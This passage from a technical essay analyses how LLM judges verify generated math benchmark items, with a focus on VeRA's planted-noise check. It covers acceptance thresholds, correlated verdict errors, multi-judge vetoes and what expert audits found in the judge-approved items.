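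That experiment shows less than it seems to, because it tests for a fault that a string comparison can detect. The same comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that matched the right one. A word count would have exposed most of the fragments, since the wrong answers averaged 2.1 words before the repair and 20.0 after it. The advantage of a rule is that a builder can rerun it and confirm that every noise answer is the intended one. Only someone who understands the question can confirm that a complete, fluent answer written by a model is wrong.

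Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw answers for each combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. If a share p of the answers is faulty, a sample of n answers contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty answer requires 13 answers when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are.

Broken noise answers could make a judge look better in noise discrimination, whereas broken answers made the judge look worse in Ballı's study. Most judges would reject "Of course, the" as the answer to a maths problem, although some have accepted equally empty openings. If all three noise answers were like this, a judge could reject them without solving the problem, approve the proposed answer and pass.

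Ballı acknowledges that rules have limits too. They cover only the errors their writers thought of, and the noise answers they produce can look unnatural. A string comparison shows only that a noise answer differs from the original answer. For a hardened variant, the original is the proposed answer, which may be wrong.

### Small cases that go wrong

Some noise answers are too easy to reject. Suppose a program counts the ordered pairs of positive whole numbers that multiply to 360 and returns 12 instead of 24. Shifting by 1 gives noise answers of 11 and 13. But every pair can be reversed, and no whole number times itself is 360, so the count must be even. A judge can reject 11 and 13 for being odd, without counting anything, and then approve 12 because it looks plausible. The wider range of shifts in VeRA's example code helps because some of them are even, which makes those noise answers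 even too.

However, that wider range can make noise answers implausible. If Alice has 5 apples and gives away 2, the answer is 3, but in 7 of 18 cases the code adds at least 3 to it, which leaves her with more apples than she started with. The problem is worse for probabilities, which the code can shift by up to 1.0. For any true probability between 0.05 and 0.95, about 53% of the noise answers fall below 0 or above 1, and a judge can reject those without reading the question closely.

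A noise answer can be correct by accident when the generated answer is wrong. A straight 100-metre fence with a post every 10 metres needs 11 posts, but a program that omits the last one returns 10. Shifting that answer by 1 can produce 11 as a noise answer. A judge that solves the problem rejects 10 and accepts 11, and the test counts both verdicts as errors. VeRA would discard the item anyway, because the two rejections of 10 exceed the one error it allows. But a builder who uses the noise trials to estimate the judge's true negative rate would record a correct verdict as a false acceptance.

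An answer of 0 causes more trouble in the example code, which never goes below zero. Every subtraction therefore returns 0 again, and on average half the noise answers are correct. A perfect judge would then fail the four-of-five requirement half the time, and the builder would lose good items. Cheng and colleagues offer this code as an example, so the program they ran may handle zero differently.

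**Correct answers in another form.** A model asked for a wrong alternative to √12 might write 2√3, which is the same number. Comparing the strings wouldn't catch this, so the builder has to compare values, for instance with algebra software. Tan and colleagues had a similar problem when their automatic grader marked some correct solutions wrong because of small formatting differences. They had GPT-4o-mini check each solution regardless of format, and removed responses where it disagreed with the grader.

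A noise answer's format can reveal that it is fake. For a proposed answer of 2.5, the example code might produce 3.148290716, because it does not round. A judge could flag that number for its extra decimal places before doing any maths. Rounding the noise answer to as many decimal places as the proposed one solves this.

The judge's prompt can also reveal which answers are noise. In the prompt they printed in February, Cheng and colleagues tell the judge that it will see the reasoning of the model that wrote the item, but their example code passes on only the question and one answer. If a builder included the reasoning, the judge could reject every noise answer simply because the reasoning ended in a different number.

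### Nearby numbers and the errors that matter

The main objection to VeRA's noise answers is that they do not resemble the mistakes an answer program makes. A program that solves for the wrong quantity or ignores a condition can return a number far from the right one. If a judge rejects numbers close to that wrong answer, this is weak evidence that it can reject the wrong answer itself.

In the harder apples problem, the right answer is the 2 apples that Alice eats, but the program returns the 6 she has left. The table shows how many of the five verdicts would match the builder's expectations for each of four imaginary judges. One set of noise answers contains numbers near 6, and the other contains amounts that a careless solver might give: the 2 apples eaten, the 4 given to Bob and the 8 left before she ate any.

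| Judge | Nearby noise (5, 7, 9) | Likely mistakes (2, 4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem correctly | 3 of 5, discarded | 2 of 5, discarded |
| Makes the same mistake as the program | 5 of 5, kept | 5 of 5, kept |
| Accepts any amount that occurs in the story | 5 of 5, kept | 2 of 5, discarded |
| Approves everything | 2 of 5, discarded | 2 of 5, discarded |

Both sets of noise answers expose a judge that approves everything, but only the likely mistakes expose a judge that follows the story and ignores what the question asks. Neither set helps when the judge and the program make the same mistake. VeRA runs this risk because GPT-5 both writes the programs for the hardened variants and judges their answers.

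The objection is therefore only partly right. On a problem without shortcuts, a judge that accepts 468 and rejects 467 and 469 has probably done a calculation that agrees with the program's. This agreement is evidence for the answer, though it is weaker when the same model wrote the program and acts as the judge. In their November version, Cheng and colleagues accurately describe the evidence from this check as "sensitivity to sampled answer errors", but the sample contains only small numerical shifts.

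A builder could produce likely mistakes by sampling a weaker model, or by altering the answer program so that it drops a condition or returns an intermediate value. In the apples problem, a program that stops one step early returns 8. Software engineers do something similar when they plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Altered programs take almost no compute to run, and the builder can automatically confirm that each result differs from the proposed answer.

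Such noise could also reveal ambiguous questions. In the triangle problem, the two readings of the angle give 600 and 375, so a judge that accepted both answers would reveal the ambiguity. Noise answers of 599 and 601 would not reveal it.

Using likely mistakes as noise answers has drawbacks too. When the proposed answer is wrong, the right answer may well be among the noise, as the 2 is in the table, and distort any estimate of the judge's true negative rate. More tempting noise will also cause more false rejections when the proposed answer is right.

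Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of noise using the same judge and the same generated items. Tan and colleagues come closest, since their wrong responses were real mistakes and judges at the time often preferred them. But those judges chose between two full responses, and the study didn't include slightly shifted answers for comparison. VeRA's 209 E variants would suit such an experiment, because experts have already confirmed their answers. A builder could plant both kinds of noise in them and count how often the judge accepts each.

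## Choosing the acceptance threshold

VeRA keeps an item when the judge gives the expected verdict in at least four of five trials. The expected verdict is to accept the proposed answer and reject the noise answers. A judge that approves everything gets two expected verdicts and a judge that rejects everything gets three, so four is the lowest threshold that excludes both. The choice between four and five depends on how many wrong answer keys a builder will tolerate and how many good items the builder is willing to lose. A builder who knows the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) can estimate both numbers for each threshold in advance.

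### Four of five against five of five

Suppose first that the verdicts are independent, so one mistake does not make another more likely, and that every noise answer really is wrong. The judge rejects each noise answer with probability TNR. It accepts the proposed answer with probability p, which equals TPR if that answer is right and 1 − TNR if it is wrong. If Bin(n, q) stands for the number of successes in n independent attempts, each with probability q, the number of expected verdicts is

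X = Bin(2, p) + Bin(3, TNR)

and the item passes if X reaches the threshold. The pass rates below are calculations from this formula, not measurements.

For a judge with a TPR and a TNR of 95%, a right item has a 95% chance of the expected verdict in every trial. It passes at four of five with probability 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 97.7%. A wrong item can pass in three ways:

- The judge accepts the wrong answer twice and rejects all three noise answers (0.21%).
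- The judge accepts the wrong answer twice and rejects two of the three noise answers (0.03%).
- The judge accepts the wrong answer once, rejects it once, and rejects all three noise answers (8.15%).

Together these cases come to 8.4%, almost all of it from the last one, where the judge caught the error once but the rule counted that rejection as a slip. A four-of-five threshold therefore accepts more wrong items than a single verdict on the proposed answer, which this judge would get wrong 5% of the time.

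The table gives the share of right items kept, followed by the share of wrong items kept.

| Judge | One verdict, no noise | Four of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95%, TNR 95% | 95% / 5% | 97.7% / 8.4% | 77.4% / 0.2% |
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 96% / 75% | 14.5% / 9.4% | 1.4% / 0.9% |
| TPR 52%, TNR 82% | 52% / 18% | 52.5% / 19.2% | 15.1% / 1.8% |

The second judge resembles most of those that Jain and colleagues measured on programming feedback. It accepts so many noise answers that about six in seven items fail. A builder would notice this low yield, but planted noise doesn't make up for a poor judge. If 80 of 1,000 candidates are wrong, a threshold of four of five leaves about 134 right items and 7 or 8 wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers falls only from 8% to 5.3%. With the first judge, it falls to 0.7%.

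The third judge is a real model, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. In a side study, Cheng and colleagues had it judge 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems. Their counts over three runs give a TPR of about 52% and a TNR of about 82%. This judge is too strict with correct answers, and a four-of-five threshold would discard nearly half of them.

A low yield can mean that many candidates are wrong or that the judge is unreliable, though. VeRA's check rejected 44% of the hardened candidates made from Beyond-AIME. A judge with a TPR and TNR of 95% would reject that many if about 47% of the candidates were wrong. A judge that gave the expected verdict in only 72% of trials would reject that many even if none were wrong. Someone has to review the rejected items to tell these cases apart. Cheng and colleagues reviewed 50 of them by hand and concluded that some were false rejections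 of extremely hard problems.

### Separate thresholds for the two kinds of trial

A single total gives the same weight to rejecting the proposed answer and accepting a noise answer. When the 95% judge checks the proposed answer twice, it has a 9.5% chance of accepting it once and rejecting it once, whether the answer is right or wrong. Such a split verdict is therefore no evidence of whether the answer is right, but a threshold of four out of five still accepts the item if the judge rejects all the noise answers.

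A builder can instead require the judge to accept the proposed answer both times and reject at least two of the three noise answers. The 95% judge meets the noise requirement with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 99.3%. The rule therefore keeps 0.95² × 99.3% = 89.6% of items with right answers and 0.05² × 99.3% = 0.25% of those with wrong answers. Compared with requiring five correct verdicts out of five, it keeps about 12 more of every hundred items with right answers and leaves the same proportion of wrong answers in the finished set.

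Adding a third trial of the proposed answer would keep more right items and fewer wrong ones than the four-of-five rule. If the judge has to give the expected verdict in at least two of the three trials of each kind, the rule keeps 98.6% of right items and 0.7% of wrong ones.

Noise answers are useful because the builder doesn't know the judge's TNR and because the TNR changes from question to question. If the judge's TPR and TNR were the same on every question, then by the same arithmetic, right and wrong items would both pass the noise trials 99.3% of the time, so the trials wouldn't help identify the wrong ones. Requiring two acceptances of the proposed answer, without noise, would work just as well in that case.

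Suppose the judge cannot solve half the questions, and it behaves like the second judge in the table on those and like the first on the rest.

| Rule | Right items kept | Wrong items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed answer accepted twice, no noise | 91.2% | 28.3% |
| Four of five | 56.1% | 8.9% |
| Separate thresholds | 52.0% | 4.5% |
| Five of five | 39.4% | 0.5% |

Here, checking the noise answers removes most of the questions on which the judge is guessing. Being strict about noise also helps, and requiring all five verdicts to be correct leaves a cleaner set than the separate thresholds do. How strict to be about noise therefore depends on how much the judge's reliability varies between questions. The case for requiring the judge to accept the proposed answer both times is stronger, at least when verdicts are independent, because wrong items get through mainly when the rule allows one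 rejection of that answer.

### VeRA's calibration on 50 items

Cheng and colleagues chose their threshold with a small experiment. Doctoral students in science and engineering independently checked 50 AIME variants, and the team compared the judge's decisions with the students'.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five | 1 | 3 |
| Five of five | 0 | 14 |

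The February version gives the 14 false rejections as 22%, but 14 of 50 is 28%. The 22% may have come from the increase from 3 to 14, which is 11 of 50.

The more serious gap is that neither version reports how many items in the sample were wrong. If only one of the 50 was wrong, the four-of-five threshold missed the only error. If ten were wrong, it caught nine of them. The experiment therefore gives a fair idea of how many good items the check rejects, but almost no idea of how many bad ones it catches.

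Even the overall rate of one false acceptance in 50 is imprecise, because a true rate of 9% would produce one or none in about 5% of such samples. The sample also came from AIME, while VeRA also hardens problems more difficult than AIME's. Experts later audited 2,299 candidates that had passed the check and found faults in about a quarter of them.

Raising the threshold from four to five would have removed one wrong item and eleven good ones. Cheng and colleagues could use the more lenient threshold because they planned an expert audit to catch wrong items that the judge accepted. For a builder without such an audit, requiring five of five or using separate thresholds seems safer, since a model can write replacements for the lost items.

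However, those replacements may not be equivalent. The February version attributes the extra false rejections to the judge's limits on harder items. If so, a stricter threshold discards hard questions more often than easy ones and shifts the benchmark towards questions the judge can already solve, which works against the method's purpose of producing difficult questions.

### Why verdicts on one item are not independent

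All five trials use the same question and the same judge. If the judge misreads the question the way the answer program did, it will probably accept the wrong answer each time, so repeated acceptances add no evidence that the answer is correct.

Error rates also vary widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the tasks or slightly fewer, but went against its majority more than 20% of the time on eight tasks. Both responses in each pair were good, so a changed verdict was not necessarily an error. The order of the responses also varied between trials.

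A judge's average error rate doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread across items, which matters when a rule counts repeated errors. Suppose a judge accepts 14% of wrong answers on average and checks each one twice. If the risk is 14% on every item, it accepts 2% of wrong answers both times. If the risk is 50% on 28% of the items and zero on the rest, it accepts 7% both times.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated the correlation ρ between a judge's errors when it judges the same item repeatedly. They sampled several verdicts from each model on each of the 419 response pairs in LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judge is always right or always wrong on a given item. It was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models.

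As a result, voting helped very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on this test. Correcting for ρ reduced it to 0.8 points.

Their correction lets the judge's accuracy differ from item to item. In place of a fixed probability p, each item gets its own probability q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameters are α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The average stays at p, but as ρ rises, more of the items have a q close to 0 or 1. For two trials the result is simple. If a judge accepts a wrong answer with average probability e, it accepts the same wrong answer twice with probability

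e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e = 5%, this gives 0.25% for independent verdicts, 3.6% for ρ = 0.7 and 4.8% for ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 0.95, showing the judge the proposed answer a second time is almost useless.

The next table shows the results of applying the same correction to VeRA's check, for the judge with a TPR and a TNR of 95%. The results are again calculated, and they assume that the two verdicts on the proposed answer are correlated with each other, that the three verdicts on noise answers are correlated with one another, and that the two groups are independent. Each cell gives right items kept, then wrong items kept.

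| Correlation ρ | Four of five | Five of five | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% / 8.4% | 77.4% / 0.2% | 89.6% / 0.25% |
| 0.7 | 91.8% / 6.0% | 86.8% / 3.3% | 89.1% / 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 90.5% / 5.0% | 89.7% / 4.5% | 90.0% / 4.5% |

As ρ rises, the three rules become hard to tell apart, because the five trials act like roughly two independent ones, one for the proposed answer and one for the noise. The strictest rule weakens most, going from accepting one wrong item in about 470 under independence to one in 30 at ρ = 0.7.

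VeRA's counts suggest a weaker correlation, at least for right items. Assuming the team applied both thresholds to the same trials, 11 of the 50 items (22%) were right and got exactly four expected verdicts. In the table, the difference between four of five and five of five is 20% of right items under independence, but only 5% at ρ = 0.7 and less than 1% at ρ = 0.95. One likely reason is that VeRA varies the noise answers, while Yang and colleagues repeated an identical prompt. Fifty items are too few to be conclusive, and they provide little evidence about wrong items, where a shared misreading would lead the judge to accept wrong answers.

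A stricter rule can also fail to improve precision. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to check answers to unsolved questions by trying them on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the correct answers withheld from the judge. OpenAI's o3 checked each answer five times. When a majority of the five verdicts was enough, o3 accepted 37 right answers and 106 wrong ones, so 25.9% of the accepted answers were right. When all five had to agree, it accepted 9 right and 25 wrong, which raised that figure only to 26.5%. The unanimous rule discarded about three-quarters of both the right and the wrong answers that the majority rule had accepted, and the share of right answers that o3 accepted fell from 56.9% to 13.9%. Disagreement among o3's verdicts on these questions had almost nothing to do with whether the answer was wrong, so no threshold could have fixed the problem.

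### Vetoes and panels of different judges

If one model repeats its own mistakes, a benchmark builder can use several models as judges instead. The rule for combining their verdicts then replaces the acceptance threshold.

Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, against 19.2% for the majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, the veto catches 23 of them and discards 42 valid ones, so the invalid share falls only from 7.5% to 5.5%.

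The judges' mistakes overlapped on valid comments too. If 14 independent judges each rejected 4% of the valid comments, about 0.2% of valid comments would be rejected by four or more judges. The veto discarded 4.5%.

The veto was also robust to missing verdicts. Nearly 10% of the judges' outputs had a missing or mismatched field. A rule that requires a certain number of approvals treats each of these as a rejection, while a veto doesn't count them. VeRA's rule requires a certain number of expected verdicts, so a builder who copies it must decide how to handle unreadable replies from the judge. Rerunning the trial takes little compute and avoids the problem.

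A threshold of four vetoes worked best on comments that people had already labelled. Other judges or another task might need a different threshold, and finding it would again require human labels.

Under the strictest veto, a single objection from any judge removes an item. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to screen about 64,000 claims about large databases. GPT-5 had written the claims and labelled each as supported by the data, contradicted by it or impossible to decide from it. Three judges, from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral, checked each claim and its label. OpenAI's models were excluded because a model tends to favour its own writing. Each judge answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense on its own, and was instructed to answer "no" when unsure.

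The rule removed about 14% of the claims, and judges flagged 5.6% for a wrong label. The 14% may overstate the share of bad claims, because three independent judges that each objected to 5% of good claims would together remove about 14% of them. The team accepted losing good claims because GPT-5 could write claims in bulk.

Theologitis and colleagues tested the panel on 150 claims that people had labelled. Only four had a problem, and the panel discarded all four. This is weak evidence for a high catch rate, because a panel that catches only half of the bad claims would still catch all four about 6% of the time. None of the four had a wrong label, so the test did not measure how well the panel catches wrong answers. The panel's judges had an easier task than VeRA's, since each saw the correct database answer that the claim was based on.

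*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) better measures the benefits and drawbacks of a single-objection rule. Three inexpensive models with access to reference solutions graded 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had also graded. The counts below follow from the precision and recall Grayzel reports.

| Rule | Right proofs accepted (of 341) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 659) | Wrong share of accepted proofs |
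|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three judges accept | 311 | 107 | 25.6% |
| All three accept | 265 | 45 | 14.5% |

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof, instead of a majority, removed 62 wrong proofs and 46 right ones. A benchmark builder with a supply of new items would accept that loss of right proofs. The same pattern of removals held on the 600 proofs that Grayzel had kept out of his exploratory work. He had also predicted that unanimity would agree best with the human graders on those 600, but it tied with the other ways of combining the judges. About one in seven of the proofs that all three judges accepted was still wrong.

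Unanimous agreement among many judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the 319 of 1,000 items where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree.

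Kohli converts the agreement into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to 1.7. Five verdicts from one judge with a correlation of 0.7 would be equivalent to only 1.3. Using different models therefore helps more than repeating one model, although each new judge adds very little after the first few. Kohli's panel was also no better than its best member, so a builder with one clearly superior judge may get worse results by letting other judges outvote it.

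### Starting from a limit on errors

The Neyman-Pearson approach, a standard way to balance two kinds of error in statistics, limits the more harmful error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI-written solutions of research problems in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Correct solutions to these problems are rare and valuable, so they limit false rejections and then try to reject as many wrong solutions as they can. A benchmark builder has the opposite priority and would limit false acceptances, then keep as many correct items as possible.

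Their experiments also show that a threshold can do little on its own. They sampled up to 64 verdicts per solution from the open model gpt-oss-120b and rejected a solution when a large enough share of its verdicts were rejections. On a set of Putnam competition problems, this caught 38.4% of the wrong solutions while losing at most 5% of the right ones, and 45.5% while losing at most 10%. More votes gave a more precise estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but the share of wrong solutions caught soon stopped rising. Changing the threshold only trades accepting wrong solutions against rejecting right ones. To reduce one error without increasing the other, a builder needs a better judge or an easier question to put to it.

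The rule also has to be tested on items known to be wrong, to show that it meets the limit on false acceptances. If it rejects all of 59 wrong items, a builder can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of such items. For a 1% limit, it would have to reject all of 299 wrong items. These figures assume that the items are independent, and 59 variants from a single faulty answer program would provide much weaker evidence. The wrong items also have to resemble the generator's real errors, and small numerical shifts often do not resemble them.

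## What human audits found in judge-checked benchmarks

The acceptance threshold determines which items are kept, but only people who solve those items can tell how many are correct. Cheng and colleagues report that such an audit of VeRA's hardened items found far more faults than their 50-item calibration had suggested.

### Six auditors and 2,299 items

The six auditors all had doctorates in science, technology, engineering or maths. They solved the items without seeing the answer programs, so plausible code could not bias their answers. Every item had already passed noise discrimination.

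Of the 2,299 items that the judge let through, 1,733 (75.4%) passed the first audit. The rest were not fit for use as they stood, but auditors repaired 454 of them, about four in five, which brought the usable total to 2,187 (95.1%). The other 112 remained unusable.

The pass rate depended heavily on the source of the seeds. It was 90.0% for items made from AIME-2024-II, one of the two 2024 AIME papers, but 63.5% for items made from AMO-Bench, a set of 50 problems on which the tested models average only 32%. The judge was therefore least reliable on the hardest material, which is what a builder most wants from a hardening method.

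Pass rates were also lower among items chosen as the hardest of their group. For each seed, VeRA can show a model several hardened variants and ask it to pick the most difficult, based on the number of steps, tricky reasoning and boundary cases. The model may well pick a flawed variant because a contradiction or muddled condition makes it look tricky. This differs from Guo's study, where the mislabelled images stood out because every model failed them.

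The experts found no errors in the 209 equivalent variants they checked from VeRA, which puts the true error rate below about 1.4% with 95% confidence if the items are independent. Those variants had to reproduce the seed's known answer, while the hardened ones only needed the judge's approval. Equivalent variants are also easier to write correctly, so the known answer cannot explain the whole gap, but the gap between no faults in 209 and 566 in 2,299 is very large.

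The 566 faults must come from well over a hundred different programs, because in the February version VeRA takes at most two hardened items from each attempt at writing a program. A few bad programs therefore cannot explain the faults either.

### One false acceptance in 50

In the calibration, the judge accepted one wrong item out of 50, or 2%. This rate and the audit's 24.6% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

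The calibration measured the faulty items that the judge kept as a share of all sampled variants, including rejected ones, while the audit measured them as a share of only the items kept. The audit's figure is therefore higher whenever the judge rejects anything. If a judge keeps 56 of 100 candidates and 14 of those are faulty, the faulty items make up 14% of the candidates but 25% of the finished benchmark, and the second figure is the one that matters to the benchmark's users.

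The two figures also count different faults. A false acceptance means the proposed answer is wrong, while an item could fail the first audit and become usable after a repair. The 4.9% of items that nobody could repair is closer to the calibration's figure, although some of the repaired items must have had wrong answers too.

The calibration also used only AIME variants, so it did not indicate how many items would fail on AMO-Bench, where auditors rejected more than a third. Even on AIME-2024-II they rejected one item in ten, so either the calibration result was a little lucky or the calibration missed some of the faults that the auditors noticed.

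### Faults that planted answers can expose

VeRA's check targets three faults: algebraic mistakes, ignored conditions and solutions for the wrong quantity. Planted answers expose some of these faults better than others.

The answer to "How many two-digit numbers are even and have digits that add up to 9?" is 5, because 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 qualify. A program whose loop stops at 89 returns 4. One that doesn't check that the numbers are even returns 9, and one that adds the numbers up instead of counting them returns 270.

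The answer 4 comes from a slip that a judge is unlikely to repeat if it works through the question, so it should reject 4 both times, and VeRA will then drop the item. A judge that cannot do the counting may approve 4, but it will probably also approve the planted answers 3 and 6, which shows that its approval is worthless. Planting nearby numbers works best in this case.

The answer 9 is more dangerous. A judge that also overlooks "even" will count nine numbers, accept 9 and reject 8 and 10, so the item passes every check. Only a planted 5 might expose the error, because seeing the right answer may lead the judge to reread the question. The answer 270 is easy to catch here because no reader would expect it, but in a long problem that defines several quantities, a judge can lose track of which one the question asks for. It would then accept the wrong answer and reject the planted ones, as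 the judge that overlooked "even" did.

Some faults are in the question's wording rather than the program. The February version of the paper already acknowledged that a program can certify an answer without certifying that the question is clear. If a judge uses the same interpretation of an ambiguous question that the program implements, it will pass the question. A human auditor who interprets it differently will get a different answer, which reveals the ambiguity. Six people are more likely to disagree about what a sentence means than one model asked five times.

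### From human-free to audited

The February version of VeRA had "Human-Free Verification" in its subtitle and promised reliable labels without human involvement, though it recommended auditing a small sample of programs to reduce the remaining risk. By November, the team had the hardened items audited before using them.

The auditors appear to have reviewed the same items that the February version used to score models, judging by the sizes of the item sets. That version lists 1,321 hardened items from the AIME papers of 1983 to 2001, 500 from Beyond-AIME, 244 from AMO-Bench, 70 from AIME-2024-II and 164 items picked for the hardest variant, which add up to exactly 2,299. The pass rates also fit these set sizes, since 63 of 70 is 90.0% and 155 of 244 is 63.5%.

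If so, about a quarter of the hardened items behind the February scores had a question or answer key that needed repair or removal. The effect on those scores is hard to predict. GPT-5.1-high scored 90.9% on the AIME-2024-II items and 64.6% on the AMO-Bench items, both slightly higher than the share of items that later passed the audit. It must therefore have matched the key on some items that the auditors found faulty. Those questions may have been ambiguous, and the model may have chosen the same interpretation that the program implemented. Alternatively, GPT-5.1 may share some mistakes with GPT-5, which wrote the programs.

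An audit of this kind brings back some of the labour that VeRA was meant to remove. At half an hour per item, 2,299 items would take about 1,150 hours, which is still far less than writing them from scratch if a professional mathematician needs days for one competition problem. VeRA also lets a builder draw fresh items from the same programs when old ones leak, but auditing an item only checks its program for one set of values, and the program may fail on the next. A builder who wants the same assurance for fresh items has to audit those too, or have someone check the program itself.

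### Good items lost

The judge also rejected some sound Beyond-AIME candidates. It rejected 44.0% of all Beyond-AIME candidates, but Cheng and colleagues do not say how many of the 50 rejections they reviewed were mistakes.

The audit puts rough limits on how well the check worked. Of every 100 Beyond-AIME candidates, the judge rejected 44 and kept 56. If the kept items passed the audit at the overall rate of 75.4%, about 42 of them were sound and 14 were faulty.

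| Sound items among the 44 rejected | Faulty items caught | Sound items lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 of 58 (76%) | 0 of 42 |
| 11 | 33 of 47 (70%) | 11 of 53 (21%) |
| 22 | 22 of 36 (61%) | 22 of 64 (34%) |
| 33 | 11 of 25 (44%) | 33 of 75 (44%) |

Even in the most favourable row, the check misses about a quarter of the faulty items. In the last row, it keeps sound and faulty items at the same rate, so it is no better than discarding 44 candidates at random. The manual review of 50 rejections must have produced the number needed to tell which row is right, and publishing it would be one of the easiest ways to learn how good the check is.

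These figures are also evidence against the more reassuring interpretation of the 44%, that the judge is 95% reliable and nearly half the candidates are wrong. With such a judge, about 7% of the items it kept would have wrong answers, but the auditors found faults in 25%. Although some of those faults were probably matters of wording, a judge that reliable would have kept fewer faulty items unless its errors were strongly correlated.

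### A ceiling on difficulty

The sound items that get rejected are unlikely to be a random sample. If a judge cannot solve a question, it tends to approve planted answers too, and the item fails whether or not its own answer is right. Under VeRA's rule, a judge that accepts 96% of right answers and rejects only 25% of wrong ones passes 14.5% of sound items, while a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones passes 97.7%. If the same model behaves like the first judge on hard questions and like the second on easier ones, and half of the sound items are hard, only about one-eighth of those that pass will be hard.

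VeRA's results look as if something like this happened. The table shows the average accuracy of the 16 models in the February version.

| Source of the seeds | Original problems | Hardened items |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001 | 89.8% | 73.6% |
| AIME-2024-II | 84.9% | 67.8% |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| AMO-Bench | 31.8% | 43.0% |

Hardening made easy problems harder, left the difficulty of Beyond-AIME unchanged, and made AMO-Bench easier. In the November version, accuracy on hardened items settles near 57%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the limit to what a judge can assess, and expect harder items to need stronger verification.

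A wrong key lowers scores and makes a benchmark look harder than it is. If the models had never matched the key on the 36.5% of AMO-Bench items that failed the audit, their accuracy on the sound items would have been about 68% instead of 43%. GPT-5.1-high's score shows that this assumption is too strong, but the sound items were probably easier than the February figure suggests.

Yuan and colleagues found more direct evidence that judges mark hard questions down. They had Qwen-Plus rate problems from MATH and assumed its answers were correct, so a good judge should have given every problem full marks. Qwen-Plus's ratings fell as the problems got harder. Harder problems led it to write longer analyses, and once the team controlled for length, difficulty no longer had a significant effect on the ratings. They suspect that a longer analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. MATH's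 errors may also be more common among its harder problems, so part of the drop may be justified.

The check may also bias the benchmark in favour of the judge. GPT-5 wrote and judged VeRA's hardened items. GPT-5-high ranked sixth of the 16 models on the original Beyond-AIME problems, with 68.0%, but first on the hardened items, with 77.6%. GPT-5.1-high came second on the hardened items, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to third. This pattern would appear if the judge kept only items it could solve, or if the answer keys repeated GPT-5's mistakes. Chance and ordinary differences between models may explain some of it, since Qwen3-max also gained 6.5 points while the average model gained 0.4.

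Auditing items one at a time won't reveal a skewed selection, because every item can still be correct. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, describe a similar problem in questions that a model had generated from long articles to train other models. One passage discussed both short-term and long-term risks of AI, but the model generated three questions about the short-term risk and one about the long-term risk. Models trained on such questions tended to answer with the short-term risk even when asked about the long-term one. In a benchmark, the same imbalance would give one topic three times the weight of the other.

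### Generated multiple-choice questions

Other builders have relied on model checks without planting wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues themselves checked a sample of 80 multiple-choice items by hand and found six faulty (7.5%). With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. They used the judge to grade the finished benchmark, not to filter it. Dropping the five items the judge flagged would have left 75, three of them faulty (4%).

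The BenchMaker pipeline checks items earlier, while writing them. GPT-4o mini reviews each part of an item and starts again if it finds a mistake. It then answers its own question several times. If the most common answer differs from the proposed one, the model compares the reasoning behind each and chooses between them. This second step resembles an audit, except that the same model writes and answers the question.

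Yuan and colleagues added these steps one at a time on maths questions. A different model, Qwen-Plus, rated how well-defined and correct the questions were, on a scale where the human-written MATH problems score 1.

| Stage | Correctness rating | Models' error rate on the hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 0.62 | 63% |
| Reviewing each part | 0.92 | 56% |
| Solving again and comparing | 1.02 | 52% |
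| With all steps to raise difficulty | 0.93 | 77% |

As the items became more correct, they also seemed to get easier. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong answer keys had been making the models look worse than they were. When the pipeline then pushed for harder questions, the error rate rose to 77% and the correctness rating fell. Wrong keys may therefore explain some of the added difficulty, but the rating could also have fallen because the judge tends to mark hard questions down. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and the hand-checked sample of 80 is too small to do so.

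### Generated programming problems

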